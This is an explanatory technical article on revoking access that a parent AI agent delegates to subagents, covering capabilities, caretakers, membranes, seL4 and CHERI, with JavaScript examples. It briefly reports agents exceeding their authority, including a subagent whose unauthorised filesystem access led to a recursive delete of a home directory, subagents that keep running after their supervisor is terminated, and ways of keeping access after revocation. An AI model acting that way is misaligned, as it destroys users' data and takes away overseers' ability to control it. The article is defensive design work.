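# Revoking access delegated to AI agents: caretakers, membranes and their limits

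## What it means to grant and withdraw access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or calling a web service, and the surrounding software carries them out. Developers often divide a task among several agents. A parent agent plans the work, starts subagents, and gives each some of its own access to files, services or credentials. Revocation means withdrawing that access, whether because the task has ended or the subagent has gone wrong.

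Operating system designers met the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when they let one program give another the right to use a file or a region of memory, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work. Language models make the problem more pressing because an agent works out which calls to make as it runs, whereas a conventional program's code fixes which calls it can make. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives access. A grantor who wants useful work has to allow for needs the agent discovers along the way, so the grant will often be wider than the task turns out to need.

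Suppose three agents are releasing a piece of software. Parent has access to a code repository and to a deployment service, which takes code from the repository and runs it on public servers. Parent gives Worker access to both. Some tests fail, so Worker starts Helper to fix them and passes on its repository access but not its deployment access. An hour later, Parent decides to withdraw the access it granted.

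### References, and access that needs none

Worker reaches the repository through a reference, which could be a pointer to an object in the same program, a file handle from the operating system, a token in a web request or a cryptographic key. Some references only name a resource. A file path, for example, identifies a directory, but something else determines whether the program may open it. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* treats naming and permission as inseparable, so a program that can point to an object through a capability can also use it.

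The alternative is ambient authority, which a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user", and give the Unix call for opening a file as an example. The program supplies a file name but no credential, and whether the call succeeds depends on the account the program runs under.

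Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes two strings to `cp`, which must then open the files itself, so it needs the authority to open any file the user might have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two open handles. On an ordinary Unix machine, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but it needs only the two handles.

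Under ambient authority, Parent has no specific grant to withdraw. If Worker runs under the same user account as Parent, it can open the repository's files whether or not Parent mentioned them. Removing the account from the repository's access list would stop both Worker and Parent. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a similar case in which a subagent issued a recursive delete that destroyed most of a user's home directory. OpenAI traced the behavior to an agent running with full filesystem access that the user's request had never authorized.

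### Passing access on, and passing on less

Delegation means that Worker gives Helper access that Worker itself received. In an object-capability system, programs can interact only through unforgeable references. To delegate access to the repository, Worker must hold references to both the repository and Helper, because Worker can pass a reference only in a message and can send a message only along a reference. If Worker and Helper are not connected, directly or through intermediaries, the transfer is impossible. Keeping them unconnected in this way does not prevent delegation when access depends on a secret string, because Worker can paste the string into any channel that carries text.

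Attenuation means passing on less than one holds, as Worker did by keeping the deployment service to itself. Capability systems automatically enforce only part of this: delegation can attenuate authority but cannot amplify it (*SADRA*, 2026). A narrow grant is not necessarily a revocable one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which sets out security goals for systems of several agents, rightly separates narrowing authority at each hop from promptly revoking a compromised agent's authority. A GitHub deploy key, for example, opens only one repository. But such keys exist outside any user's account and have no timed expiration, according to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy [GA]* (2024), so one that Parent forgets about keeps working.

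### Permission and authority

A program can also cause effects on a resource it has no access to. Miller and Shapiro explain this with two programs, Alice and Bob, and the Unix file `/etc/passwd`, which Alice has permission to read and Bob does not. Alice reads the file and sends Bob copies of the text, which breaks no rule of the system. Bob still has no permission to read the file, but has authority to read it through Alice, which acts as a proxy.

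Miller and Shapiro use "permission" to mean what a program may do to objects it can access directly. They use "authority" to mean every effect it can cause, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019), a later formalization, uses "authority" only for the indirect effects.

Bob's authority depends on Alice's permission to read the file, her permission to talk to Bob, and her habit of forwarding the text to him. An administrator can find the two permissions in the system's records, but not the habit, because it is part of how Alice behaves. Ending any one of the three cuts Bob off from future versions of the file. Revoking Bob's own permission to read the file does nothing, because he never had one.

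Helper is in Bob's position with respect to the deployment service. It has no permission there, but if Worker deploys whatever Helper commits to the repository, Helper can change what runs on the public servers. The deployment service's access list will show only Parent and Worker, so Parent cannot stop this by removing Helper from the list.

Parent has to decide how far to trust Worker not to act as a proxy. Miller and Shapiro distinguish two ways of bounding what a program might come to reach. The first considers only who holds which references and assumes that any program might pass on anything it can. It can reliably show that a program won't reach something, but otherwise shows only that it might. The second gives a tighter bound by also considering how some of the programs behave. They recommend the first for potential adversaries and the second only for components whose workings the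 grantor has reason to understand. A subagent driven by a language model seems to count as a potential adversary, even if it usually behaves well, because a hostile document may redirect it.

### The claim that capabilities are irrevocable

With an access control list, each resource has a list of who may use it, and its owner revokes access by deleting an entry. In a capability system, the holder has the access right. Chander, Mitchell and Dean (2001), in *A State-Transition Model of Trust Management and Access Control*, concluded that in capability systems modeled as unforgeable references "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues quote this conclusion as an example of what they call the Irrevocability Myth.

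Miller and Shapiro accept the premises of the argument that capabilities can't be revoked. Once a program holds a capability, only that program can drop it, and not even the creator of the resource can remove it. Holding the capability is also enough to get access, with no further check. So if Parent hands Worker a plain reference to the repository, Parent has given what Miller and Shapiro call "unconditional, full, and perpetual access", and can't later withdraw it.

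The conclusion fails because Parent can choose what to hand over. Instead of a reference to the repository, Parent gives Worker a reference to a caretaker, a small object that forwards each request to the repository. Parent keeps a separate control that stops the forwarding. When Parent uses it, Worker still has the reference but can no longer use it to reach the repository. Helper loses access at the same moment, because Worker could only pass on access to the caretaker. Redell described this scheme in 1974, twenty-seven years before Chander and his co-authors called revocation infeasible.

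Miller and Shapiro attribute the claim's persistence to the habit of analyzing permissions alone. On that analysis, the recipient only ever had permission to use the forwarder, not the resource, and keeps that permission after access is cut off, so nothing appears to have been revoked. Audits that look only at permissions have the same flaw. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone permitted to access a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list omits anyone whose access runs through a forwarder, so it would reveal less about Parent's subagents the more carefully Parent restricts them.

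Miller and colleagues give a second explanation for the irrevocability claim, one more relevant to today's agents. People often picture capabilities as keys that anyone can copy and that open inert locks. In that model, nothing can stand between key and lock to forward a request, so the claim is true. Access tokens and SSH keys are much more like these keys than like object references. Either the service that checks the key must be able to refuse requests, or an intermediary that can refuse them must hold the key and never show it to the agent.

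Parent can use a forwarder to revoke Worker's access only under certain conditions. Parent has to set up the forwarder before granting access, because it cannot insert one behind a direct reference that Worker already holds. Switching off the forwarder also does not affect rights Worker had from elsewhere, such as its own account on the deployment service. *SADRA* adds that the indirection suffices when a single enforcement point mediates every access. If several enforcement points receive notice of a revocation at different times, a revoked capability may keep working at those that have not yet received it.

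### Four aims under one name

Suppose Parent has met these conditions and now revokes the access. "Revocation" can mean any of four results:

1. Refuse new use by the recipient. Worker's next request to the repository fails.
2. Refuse use by anyone to whom the recipient passed the access. Helper's next request fails too.
3. Prevent effects from work already started. A deployment that Worker queued ten minutes ago does not go live.
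4. Recover what the recipient obtained. Worker no longer has the source code it downloaded, or the password it found there.

People who write about revocation often want several of these aims at once. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents acting on a user's accounts, proposes that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated execution and, where applicable, trigger obligations to delete data. These demands are sensible, but no single mechanism meets them all, and a method can fully achieve the first aim while failing the other three.

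Suppose the repository is on GitHub. Parent lets Worker act through a GitHub App, an integration registered with GitHub, and Worker receives a user access token with administrative rights over the repository. Worker registers a deploy key for Helper, downloads a clone of the code, and queues a deployment. Then Parent revokes the token. Worker's next request with it fails, and a dashboard that tracks tokens would show the revocation as successful.

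Helper's deploy key still works because revoking a GitHub App user access token does not delete a deploy key created with it, according to GitHub's *Deploy keys*. If Worker had held an OAuth app token, revoking it would have deleted the key. With a personal access token, deleting the token removes the key, but regenerating the token does not. Whether Helper loses access therefore depends on which kind of token Parent issued. Organizational boundaries can cause the same failure. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) show a revocation that reaches the recipient but misses an agent in another company's system to which the recipient had delegated. Terminating Worker is no remedy either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes subagents that keep running, unseen and ungoverned, after the supervisor that launched them is terminated.

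The queued deployment may also go ahead. If the deployment service checked Worker's credentials when it accepted the job, it may not check them again. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) construct a case in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token that initiated it and detects that the local process has exited. A remote worker can still act on a message from the task that was already in a queue.

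Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, produced a failure of this kind in Kafka, a system whose servers store streams of records. He paused a write request just after Kafka had authorized it, waited until every server in the test cluster had applied the revocation, and then let the request resume. Kafka appended the record. The revocation was complete only for new requests, though most administrators would consider a revocation complete once it had reached every server. Some overlap is unavoidable, since a grantor may revoke access while an action is executing. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, ask that governance frameworks specify whether actions already in progress may finish.

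Revoking access does not delete Worker's clone. When an organization removes a collaborator from a private repository, GitHub also deletes that person's forks, which are copies on GitHub's own servers. But GitHub's *Managing an individual's access to an organization repository* warns that the collaborator keeps any local clones, since GitHub cannot delete files on somebody else's disk. Zhu and Wang designed their protocol to certify that a withdrawn grant has no remaining path to a new protected effect. It does not guarantee that effects from before the cutoff will be reversed or that information an agent has already seen will be erased.

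## Granting through a caretaker that can be switched off

A caretaker takes about ten lines of code. Suppose Parent, Worker and Helper are components of one JavaScript program, and `repository` is an object with methods for reading files and opening branches. The function below takes the repository and a list of method names. It returns the caretaker, for Parent to give away, and a `revoke` function, for Parent to keep.

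```js
function makeCaretaker(target, methods) {
  const caretaker = {};
  for (const name of methods) {
    caretaker[name] = (...args) => {
      if (target === null) throw new Error("access revoked");
      return target[name](...args);
    };
  }
  const revoke = () => { target = null; };
  return { caretaker: Object.freeze(caretaker), revoke };
}
```

The caretaker and `revoke` share the variable `target`, which no code outside the function can read or change. Freezing the caretaker prevents a recipient from replacing its methods, which would affect any other agent using the same caretaker.

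Here is a complete grant, from start to finish:

```js
const { caretaker: repoForWorker, revoke: cutWorker } =
  makeCaretaker(repository, ["readFile", "getBranch"]);
worker.start(repoForWorker);          // Parent grants access

repoForWorker.readFile("README.md");  // Worker's call returns the text
cutWorker();                          // Parent revokes
repoForWorker.readFile("README.md");  // Worker's call throws "access revoked"
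```

When Worker first calls `readFile`, the caretaker finds the repository in `target`, forwards the call and returns the answer. `cutWorker` then sets `target` to null. Worker's second call still reaches the caretaker, which throws an error because it has nothing to forward the call to. Parent doesn't have to touch Worker's memory or know where Worker has stored the caretaker or how many copies it has made. The caretaker checks `target` only at the start of a call, so a call that the repository has already accepted carries on.

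### Redell's design and later versions

Most present readers know Redell's 1974 scheme through two papers. Miller and Shapiro give a slightly simplified version in E, a programming language built around object capabilities. Their caretaker catches any message and forwards its name and arguments to the resource, so it needs no list of methods. The revoker is a separate object with a single method, which sets the variable it shares with the caretaker to null.

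Miller and colleagues draw the same mechanism as two forwarders. The recipient gets the forwarding facet, F, and the grantor keeps the revoking facet, R. Messages go to F and then through R to the resource. When the grantor signals R to stop forwarding, R drops its pointer to the resource.

Forwarding every message lets one short piece of code guard any kind of object, but it is risky in JavaScript. Almost every JavaScript object inherits a method named `valueOf`, which returns the object itself. If `makeCaretaker` forwarded that call to the repository, Worker would get a direct reference to it. Miller and Shapiro's simple caretaker assumes that the resource won't give its clients direct access to itself, and an ordinary JavaScript object breaks that assumption by default. The list of method names avoids the problem and also lets Parent grant less than full access to the repository.

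The extra step adds some time to each call. According to Miller and colleagues, Karger worried that a large number of revokers could slow a system down, and proposed that the hardware store the endpoint of each chain of forwarders in a cache. The capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS adopted this optimization. The cache must be cleared on revocation, or the old route stays open. Parent probably doesn't need a cache, since an extra function call takes far less time than a language model takes to choose its next action.

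A caretaker can also be a separate program. Miller and Shapiro describe a Unix version in which Bob writes requests to a socket, and a process running with Alice's permissions reads them and decides which to carry out. This suits agents better than a shared JavaScript program, because the operating system can keep Worker from accessing the caretaker's memory.

### JavaScript's built-in version

JavaScript has a caretaker of its own, `Proxy.revocable`. A JavaScript proxy is an object that stands in front of another object, the target, and passes operations to it. A second object, the handler, can change what happens to each operation. According to MDN's *Proxy.revocable()*, a reference page for web developers, the feature has worked across browsers since December 2017. It returns the proxy and a `revoke` function together:

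```js
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(repository, {});
proxy.readFile("README.md");  // returns the text
revoke();
proxy.readFile("README.md");  // throws a TypeError
```

Revocation is permanent, and calling `revoke` again does nothing. Revocation also detaches the target from the proxy, so JavaScript can reclaim the target's memory if nothing else refers to it, even if Worker never discards the proxy.

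Because the handler here is empty, reading `proxy.readFile` without calling it returns the repository's own function. Worker can save that function in a variable before the revocation and call it afterward. The call will succeed if the function gets its data from enclosing variables, as many JavaScript functions do, and doesn't depend on the object it was called on. The handwritten `makeCaretaker` doesn't have this gap, because the function that Worker could save contains the check. To close the gap in the proxy version, Parent has to write a handler that intercepts property reads and returns a function with a similar check.

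### Passing the caretaker on

If Worker gives Helper the same caretaker that Parent gave Worker, the two lose access together, and Worker has no way to cut Helper off alone. If Worker wants that option, it can make a second caretaker in front of the first:

```js
const { caretaker: repoForHelper, revoke: cutHelper } =
  makeCaretaker(repoForWorker, ["readFile"]);
```

Helper's calls now pass through Worker's caretaker, then Parent's, before reaching the repository. They succeed only while both caretakers are on. Worker has also withheld `getBranch`. Worker could not have added a method that Parent left out, because the call would fail at Parent's caretaker.

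Parent might instead make a separate caretaker for Helper directly in front of the repository. The three arrangements differ in who can cut off whom:

| Arrangement | Who can cut off Helper alone | Who can cut off Worker alone | Who can cut off both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker gives Helper its own caretaker | Nobody | Nobody | Parent |
| Worker puts a second caretaker in front of its own | Worker | Nobody | Parent |
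| Parent makes a separate caretaker for each | Parent | Parent | Parent, using both revokers |

Chaining lets each agent set its own policy without telling the others. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a program called Q builds a component that might have bugs, so Q puts a caretaker in front of the access it lends to that component. Cassie, who gave Q the access, relies only on the restrictions she built herself. She doesn't need to know about Q's caretaker and treats Q's component as part of Q.

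That independence is a problem if Helper misbehaves and Worker won't or can't use `cutHelper`, because Parent then has to cut off both agents. A parent that may need to cut off Helper separately should issue Helper's caretaker itself. Even then, Worker can carry out requests for Helper or give it Worker's own caretaker.

### Choices to make before granting

A separate caretaker for each recipient is usually the better default, because Parent can then stop one agent without interrupting the rest. Parent can still have a single switch for the whole task. Terse Systems' *Managing Capabilities*, the documentation for a Scala library, shows how to combine several revokers into one that triggers them all. The combined revoker covers only the revokers Parent put into it, so Parent has to add one for each agent that joins later. An early-stage JavaScript proposal, *mass proxy revocation*, would avoid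 this by letting a program attach a shared signal to many proxies as it creates them and later revoke them all through that signal.

Parent can safely share the revoker with a monitoring program that shouldn't read the code, because in Miller and Shapiro's design the revoker lets its holder end access but not use the resource. Terse Systems describes a stricter arrangement in which a supervisor checks each method's name before the call goes through, and access ends at the first call the supervisor rejects.

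The switch can also be reversible. *The Heart of Spritely*, a Spritely Institute paper about software for decentralized communities, includes a tutorial in which Lauren, who runs a local newspaper, gives Robert revocable access to its administrative controls. Robert changes the title of her article without asking. Lauren switches off his access, talks to him, and then restores it by setting the value that revoked it back to false. Reversible revocation works well for a misunderstanding between colleagues. If Parent suspects that a malicious document has taken control of Worker, it seems safer to revoke Worker's access permanently and grant new access to a new subagent, because nobody can then switch the old access back on by mistake.

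Access can also end automatically. Terse Systems' timed version records a deadline when it grants access and checks the clock before each call. The first call after the deadline triggers the revoker and fails. Another version ends access after a set number of calls, which Terse Systems recommends for a worker that may not run until much later. In the published example, a bug makes the function ignore its `count` argument and always allow exactly one call. This bug is on the safe side, but one that allowed extra calls would be easy to miss, so it is worth testing a five-call limit by making a sixth call.

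Finally, Parent can record what each recipient does. Spritely's caretaker logs the recipient's name, the object and the arguments before it forwards a call, which is how Lauren found out who had changed her title. The name in the log is that of the person she gave the caretaker to, who may not be the person who acted. Later in the tutorial, Robert sets up a guest article before going on vacation and lets a schoolteacher approve it. The teacher's approval goes through Robert's caretaker, so Lauren sees Robert's name in the log and asks him why he is working. Parent's log would likewise attribute Helper's calls to Worker. Spritely regards this as a feature, since Robert is responsible for what he passes on.

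Spritely's code checks for revocation before it writes to the log, so it doesn't record refused calls. For agents, it would be better to log those too. If Worker is still trying to reach the repository an hour after Parent revoked its access, Parent should know that Worker is still running.

### Failures and how they show

Sometimes Worker has a direct reference to the repository. Parent may have passed it one before deciding to use a caretaker, or another component may have done so. Ordinary JavaScript makes this easy, because any part of a program can leave an object in a global variable for another part to pick up. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java and Smalltalk from the object-capability model for a similar reason. The sign of such a reference is that, after the revocation, the repository's log shows activity by Worker but the caretaker's log shows no successful calls.

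Switching off the caretaker doesn't disable a reference that bypasses it, so Miller and Shapiro propose controlling how the recipient starts. If Parent creates Worker from code alone and supplies every reference it begins with, Worker has no route around the caretaker. An agent that was already running when Parent met it may have one. Parent should therefore start a new subagent for sensitive work instead of lending access to an existing one.

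Parent may not notice that it has lost a revoker until it needs to use it. If Parent keeps `cutWorker` only in a local variable, the revoker is lost when the function returns, but Worker's caretaker keeps working. Storing every revoker in a table under the name of its recipient prevents this. If the caretaker runs inside Parent's process, a crash of that process ends both. A caretaker that runs as a separate process can outlive the agent that created it, so it should also have an expiry time.

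The opposite mistake is to let Worker have the revoker. `Proxy.revocable` makes this easy, because it returns the proxy and the `revoke` function in one object, and a careless programmer may pass on the whole object. If the switch is permanent, Worker can at most end its own access and that of anyone sharing the caretaker. Parent would see refusals that it didn't order. Leaking a reversible switch is more serious, because Worker can restore access after Parent has cut it off. Parent would see calls in the caretaker's log that succeeded after the revocation.

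The failure most likely to get past a test comes from a method that returns another object. Parent's grant included `getBranch`, which returns an object representing one branch of the repository:

```js
const branch = repoForWorker.getBranch("main");  // before revocation
cutWorker();
repoForWorker.getBranch("main");                 // throws "access revoked"
branch.commit("change the login page");          // still works
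```

The caretaker forwarded the call to `getBranch` and returned the real branch object, so `branch` is a direct reference and calls to `branch.commit` bypass the caretaker. A test that revokes access and then tries only the repository will pass, even though commits continue to appear on the main branch. Objects can also be exposed through arguments. If Worker registers a function for the repository to call after each commit, and the repository passes the branch object to that function, Worker gets the same direct reference.

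Spritely's tutorial has this leak. When Robert uses his caretaker to create a new article, the call returns the article and an editor object that can change it. The caretaker passes the editor back without wrapping it. If Lauren revokes Robert's access, he can't publish anything new, but he can still rewrite every article whose editor he kept. The log will show that he created those articles, but not that he edited them. The tutorial's revocation code is otherwise careful, which suggests the leak is easy to overlook.

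One remedy is to offer only methods that take and return plain data. Parent could replace `getBranch` with a method such as `commitToBranch(name, change)`, which returns a line of text. Every commit then passes through the caretaker. This works for a small interface but becomes awkward when a service has many kinds of object that refer to one another. In that case, it is better to wrap each object on its way out. With either approach, a useful test is to collect every object Worker can obtain before the revocation and try each one afterward.

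### Erasing the references themselves

Switching off a caretaker leaves the recipient's reference in place but makes it useless. Some systems can remove or disable the reference itself, so the grantor can give direct access that is still revocable, without setting up a forwarder first.

The operating system kernel seL4 can track and revoke copies of a capability because programs never hold capabilities in their own memory. The kernel stores them in tables, and a program refers to a capability by its slot. Programs can copy capabilities, send them to one another or derive weaker ones, but the kernel carries out each operation and records which capability came from which in a capability derivation tree. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel follows the tree and removes every capability derived from that one. If Parent gave Worker a copy and Worker gave one to Helper, Parent can remove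 both by revoking the original.

This might not solve the problem with `getBranch`. If the repository were a separate program that created a new capability for each branch, a branch capability would derive from one the repository holds, not from Parent's, so it would still work after Parent revoked access to the repository.

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a set of extensions to computer processors, has no such table. It replaces the pointers that programs use to find data in memory with capabilities, which programs store alongside their other data. Each capability includes the range of memory it covers and the operations it allows. The hardware also keeps a validity tag for each capability, a separate bit that ordinary instructions can clear but not set. Without a valid tag, a capability can't be used to access memory.

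A CHERI processor doesn't have to consult a central table when a program uses a capability, so each use is fast, but revocation is slow. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) explains that revoking a capability and everything derived from it means searching memory and the processor's registers for every copy and clearing its tag. CHERI systems do this mainly to stop programs from using memory they have already released, not to take access away from another agent, but in both cases a program may have copied the stale reference any number of times.

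A system called Cornucopia carries out the search. When a program releases a block of memory, Cornucopia quarantines the block and marks it in a separate map. A sweep begins once the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the memory available for such blocks (*CHERI-D*, 2026). The sweep searches registers, stack, heap, global data and kernel memory (*CHERI under Fault Injection*, 2026) and clears the tag of every capability that points to a marked block. The program can reuse the memory only after the sweep.

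The original Cornucopia had to halt the whole program during the last part of the sweep. Its successor, Cornucopia Reloaded, largely avoids the pause. If the program tries to load a capability from a page of memory that the sweep hasn't reached, the processor stops only that load until the page has been checked. In both versions, an old capability keeps working after the memory is released until the sweep ends. Cornucopia can sweep immediately after every release, but Gülmez and colleagues describe the resulting slowdown as severe. With a caretaker, the next call after revocation fails, so there is no such delay.

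Gülmez and colleagues blame these problems on CHERI's complete removal of indirection, meaning any central point through which access could be controlled. Their design, PICASSO, restores a little of it. Each capability carries a label, called a color, that links it to a block of memory. The processor looks up the color in a table to check whether it is still valid, so one change to the table disables every copy at once. They call this "retracting" capabilities, as distinct from permanently revoking each one. A caretaker does much the same in software. PICASSO slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by about 5 percent, and it caught the errors in more than 2,800 test programs without a false alarm.

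PICASSO has the same caching problem as chains of forwarders. *FRESCO* (2026) notes that PICASSO works correctly only if, after each change to the table, software issues a special instruction that flushes a buffer of stored entries.

A system can erase references only if it can find them all. The seL4 kernel can find them because it stores every capability itself, and a CHERI sweep can because the validity tag distinguishes a capability from ordinary data. Most programming languages have no comparable way to erase references. JavaScript's runtime traces references to reclaim unused memory, but it gives Parent no operation for deleting the ones that Worker holds. An access token is even harder to erase, because neither a kernel nor a sweep on Parent's machine can find a string that Worker has sent to another company's server.

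## Extending revocation to everything reached through a grant

A membrane is a caretaker that also wraps every object passed through it, in either direction, and ties all the wrappers to one switch. If Parent lends Worker the repository through a membrane, `getBranch` returns a wrapper around the branch, which stops working when the repository's wrapper does. Parent doesn't have to list the objects in advance, because the membrane starts with a single wrapper and adds others as objects cross.

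Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) presents a half-page implementation of a membrane in E. The pattern is older. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* lists the operating system KeyKOS and the distributed system DCCS among the systems that used it.

A simple caretaker relies on the resource not to expose itself, and Miller recommends a membrane when the grantor can't count on that. A membrane stays between Worker and the repository even if both try to bypass it.

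However, a membrane can make a grant much wider. The caretaker in the earlier example offered only two methods, but a membrane without a list of allowed methods offers everything Worker can reach by reading properties and calling methods. If a branch links to its owner's account, and the account links to other repositories, Worker can use those too until Parent revokes the access. Parent can narrow the grant by giving the membrane a list of allowed methods for each kind of object. Murray gives the example of a membrane that allows only reading and applies that limit to every object reached through it.

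### How a membrane treats each value

Call the repository's side of the membrane the inside and Worker's side the outside. Whenever a value crosses, the membrane applies one of four rules:

1. Plain data, such as text or a number, passes unchanged.
2. An object crossing for the first time gets a new wrapper, and the receiving side gets only the wrapper.
3. An object that has crossed before gets the same wrapper as last time.
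4. If a wrapper returns to the side its object came from, the membrane passes on the original object.

Here is a small JavaScript version:

```js
function makeMembrane(root) {
  let on = true;
  const outward = new WeakMap();  // inside object  -> its counterpart outside
  const inward = new WeakMap();   // outside object -> its counterpart inside

  function cross(value, forward, back) {
    if (Object(value) !== value) return value;          // rule 1
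    if (forward.has(value)) return forward.get(value);  // rules 3 and 4

    const use = (action) => {
      if (!on) throw new Error("access revoked");
      try { return cross(action(), forward, back); }
      catch (error) { throw cross(error, forward, back); }
    };
    const shadow = typeof value === "function" ? () => {} : {};
    const wrapper = new Proxy(shadow, {                 // rule 2
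      get: (_, name) => use(() => Reflect.get(value, name)),
      apply: (_, self, args) => use(() => Reflect.apply(
        value,
        cross(self, back, forward),
        args.map((arg) => cross(arg, back, forward)))),
    });
    forward.set(value, wrapper);
    back.set(wrapper, value);
    return wrapper;
  }

  const revoke = () => { on = false; };
  return { wrapped: cross(root, outward, inward), revoke };
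}
```

The function `cross` takes a value and two tables, `forward` for the direction the value is traveling and `back` for the opposite direction. JavaScript runs the handler's `get` function when code reads a property of the wrapper, and `apply` when code calls the wrapper as a function. Both check the variable `on`, which every wrapper shares. Results travel in the same direction as the wrapped object, but arguments travel the other way, so `apply` swaps the tables for arguments.

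This version shows the mechanism but is not safe against hostile code. For one thing, it forwards any property name, including those that every JavaScript object inherits, some of which give access to ways to run new code. A membrane for an untrusted agent has to refuse such names.

### Why it needs two tables

An object with several wrappers appears to be several objects, a problem that Keil and Thiemann call schizophrenia in *Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript*. If the membrane made a new wrapper each time Worker fetched the main branch, comparing two of the results with `===` would return `false`, as if they were different branches.

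A membrane can't change the result of `===`, because JavaScript's proxies can't intercept it. Van Cutsem and Miller (2012), who describe these proxies in *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API*, excluded `===` so that comparing the same two objects always gives the same answer and never gives either object access to the other. The membrane therefore has to supply the same wrapper for a given object every time, and it uses the tables to find that wrapper.

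The membrane adds one entry to each table when it creates a wrapper. For a branch that goes out, `outward` links the branch to its wrapper, so the membrane can reuse the wrapper when the branch goes out again. `inward` links the wrapper to the branch, so the membrane can recover the branch when Worker passes the wrapper back in.

Miller's version has no tables, so it wraps a returning wrapper a second time. He says that his simplified code has the security properties he needs but isn't yet efficient enough for practical use. Suppose Worker passes a branch to a method that sets the repository's default branch. Because nothing unwraps the branch, the repository stores a wrapper around a wrapper around its own branch. Requests through it succeed until Parent revokes Worker's access, and then the repository loses its default branch.

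An ordinary table would keep in memory every object that ever crossed the membrane. A `WeakMap` avoids this, because an entry doesn't prevent JavaScript from reclaiming the object used as its key. Van Cutsem and Miller note that this holds even when the stored value refers back to the key, as a membrane's wrappers do.

### A commit with a callback

Suppose that `commit` takes a description of a change and a function to call when the tests for that change finish. Worker fetches a branch and commits to it:

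```js
const { wrapped: repoForWorker, revoke: cutWorker } = makeMembrane(repository);
worker.start(repoForWorker);

// Worker's code
const branch = repoForWorker.getBranch("main");
const onTested = (tested) => { console.log(tested === branch); };
branch.commit("fix the login page", onTested);
```

Worker first reads `getBranch` from the wrapped repository. The membrane finds the real method, wraps it and returns the wrapper. When Worker calls this wrapper, the membrane passes in the text `"main"` unchanged and replaces `repoForWorker`, the object on which Worker called the method, with the real repository. The repository returns its branch object, which has not crossed the membrane before, so the membrane makes a wrapper and records the object and its wrapper in its tables. Worker stores this wrapper in `branch`.

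The call to `commit` sends an object, `onTested`, in the opposite direction. `onTested` belongs to Worker, so the membrane makes a wrapper for it on the inside. The repository stores that wrapper, starts the tests and returns.

When the tests finish a few minutes later, the repository calls the stored wrapper with the real branch as its argument. The branch has already gone out once, so the membrane finds it in `outward` and gives Worker's function the wrapper that Worker already has. The comparison therefore prints `true`.

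If Parent calls `cutWorker` before the tests finish, the references are as follows:

| Who holds it | Reference | Before revocation | After revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Wrapper around the repository | Works | Throws an error |
| Worker | Wrapper around the branch | Works | Throws an error |
| Worker | A copy of `branch.commit` saved in a variable | Works | Throws an error |
| Worker | Its own function `onTested` | Works | Works |
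| Helper | Any of these wrappers, if Worker passed it on | Works | Throws an error |
| Repository | Its own branch object | Works | Works |
| Repository | Wrapper around `onTested` | Works | Throws an error |
| Parent | The repository | Works | Works |
| Parent | `worker`, the object it called to start Worker | Works | Works |

The repository's reference to Worker's callback stops working because the same variable controls wrappers on both sides of the membrane. This is usually what Parent wants, since the repository could otherwise use the callback to keep sending Worker objects or information. But the repository may not be written to handle a failed callback. If Worker had registered a function to run after every commit, another agent's commit could trigger it after the revocation, and the uncaught error may make that commit appear to have failed.

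Parent can prevent this by removing Worker's callbacks when it revokes the access. In *Proxies and preventExtensions* (2016), a discussion among people working on JavaScript's design, Van Cutsem points out that the code that creates a revocable proxy can wrap the proxy's `revoke` function in another function that also does any necessary cleanup, and share only the wrapper. The same approach works for a membrane. The cleanup should come after revocation, so that Worker can't register another callback between the two steps.

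The last row of the table shows how Parent can give Worker a direct reference to a branch, which Parent has to watch for. `worker` never crossed the membrane, so Parent can still use it to send Worker a message, and that message can include a branch object.

Parent may also want separate membranes for Worker and Helper, so that it can cut off either one alone. Each membrane has its own tables and recognizes only its own wrappers. If Worker gives Helper a wrapped branch, Helper can still use that branch after Parent cuts off Helper's membrane, but loses it when Parent cuts off Worker's, even if Parent wants Helper to continue. If Helper passes the branch to the repository through its own membrane, the repository receives a double wrapper that it doesn't recognize as its own branch. It is simpler to have Helper fetch the branch itself.

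### Frozen properties and shadow targets

A JavaScript program can freeze an object, which permanently fixes its properties. Van Cutsem and Miller wanted code to be able to rely on this even when the object is a proxy, so JavaScript checks each result from the handler against the proxy's target. If the target has a frozen property, the handler must return exactly the value stored there, or JavaScript throws an error.

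This rule causes a problem for a membrane whose proxies use the real objects as their targets. Suppose the repository is a frozen object whose `main` property holds the main branch. When Worker reads `main`, the membrane should return a wrapper, but the wrapper and the branch are different objects, so JavaScript throws an error. Returning the real branch would avoid the error but give Worker a direct reference to it.

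The solution is to build each proxy on a separate object, called a shadow target. When Worker reads `main`, the membrane wraps the branch, stores the wrapper as a frozen property of the shadow, and returns the wrapper. JavaScript then checks the returned wrapper against the shadow's property, and the two match. *Trustworthy Proxies* (Van Cutsem and Miller, 2013) describes the technique.

A shadow must be the same kind of object as the one it represents. According to *The concepts driving a membrane*, from the documentation for the JavaScript library es-membrane, code can call a proxy as a function only if its shadow is a function, and a proxy can look like an array only if its shadow is an array. `makeMembrane` therefore chooses between an empty function and an empty object. A contributor to *Membranes, unmediated access to objects through Object.getPrototypeOf* estimates that wrapping a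 completely frozen set of objects doubles the memory used, because each object needs a shadow with its own copy of the properties.

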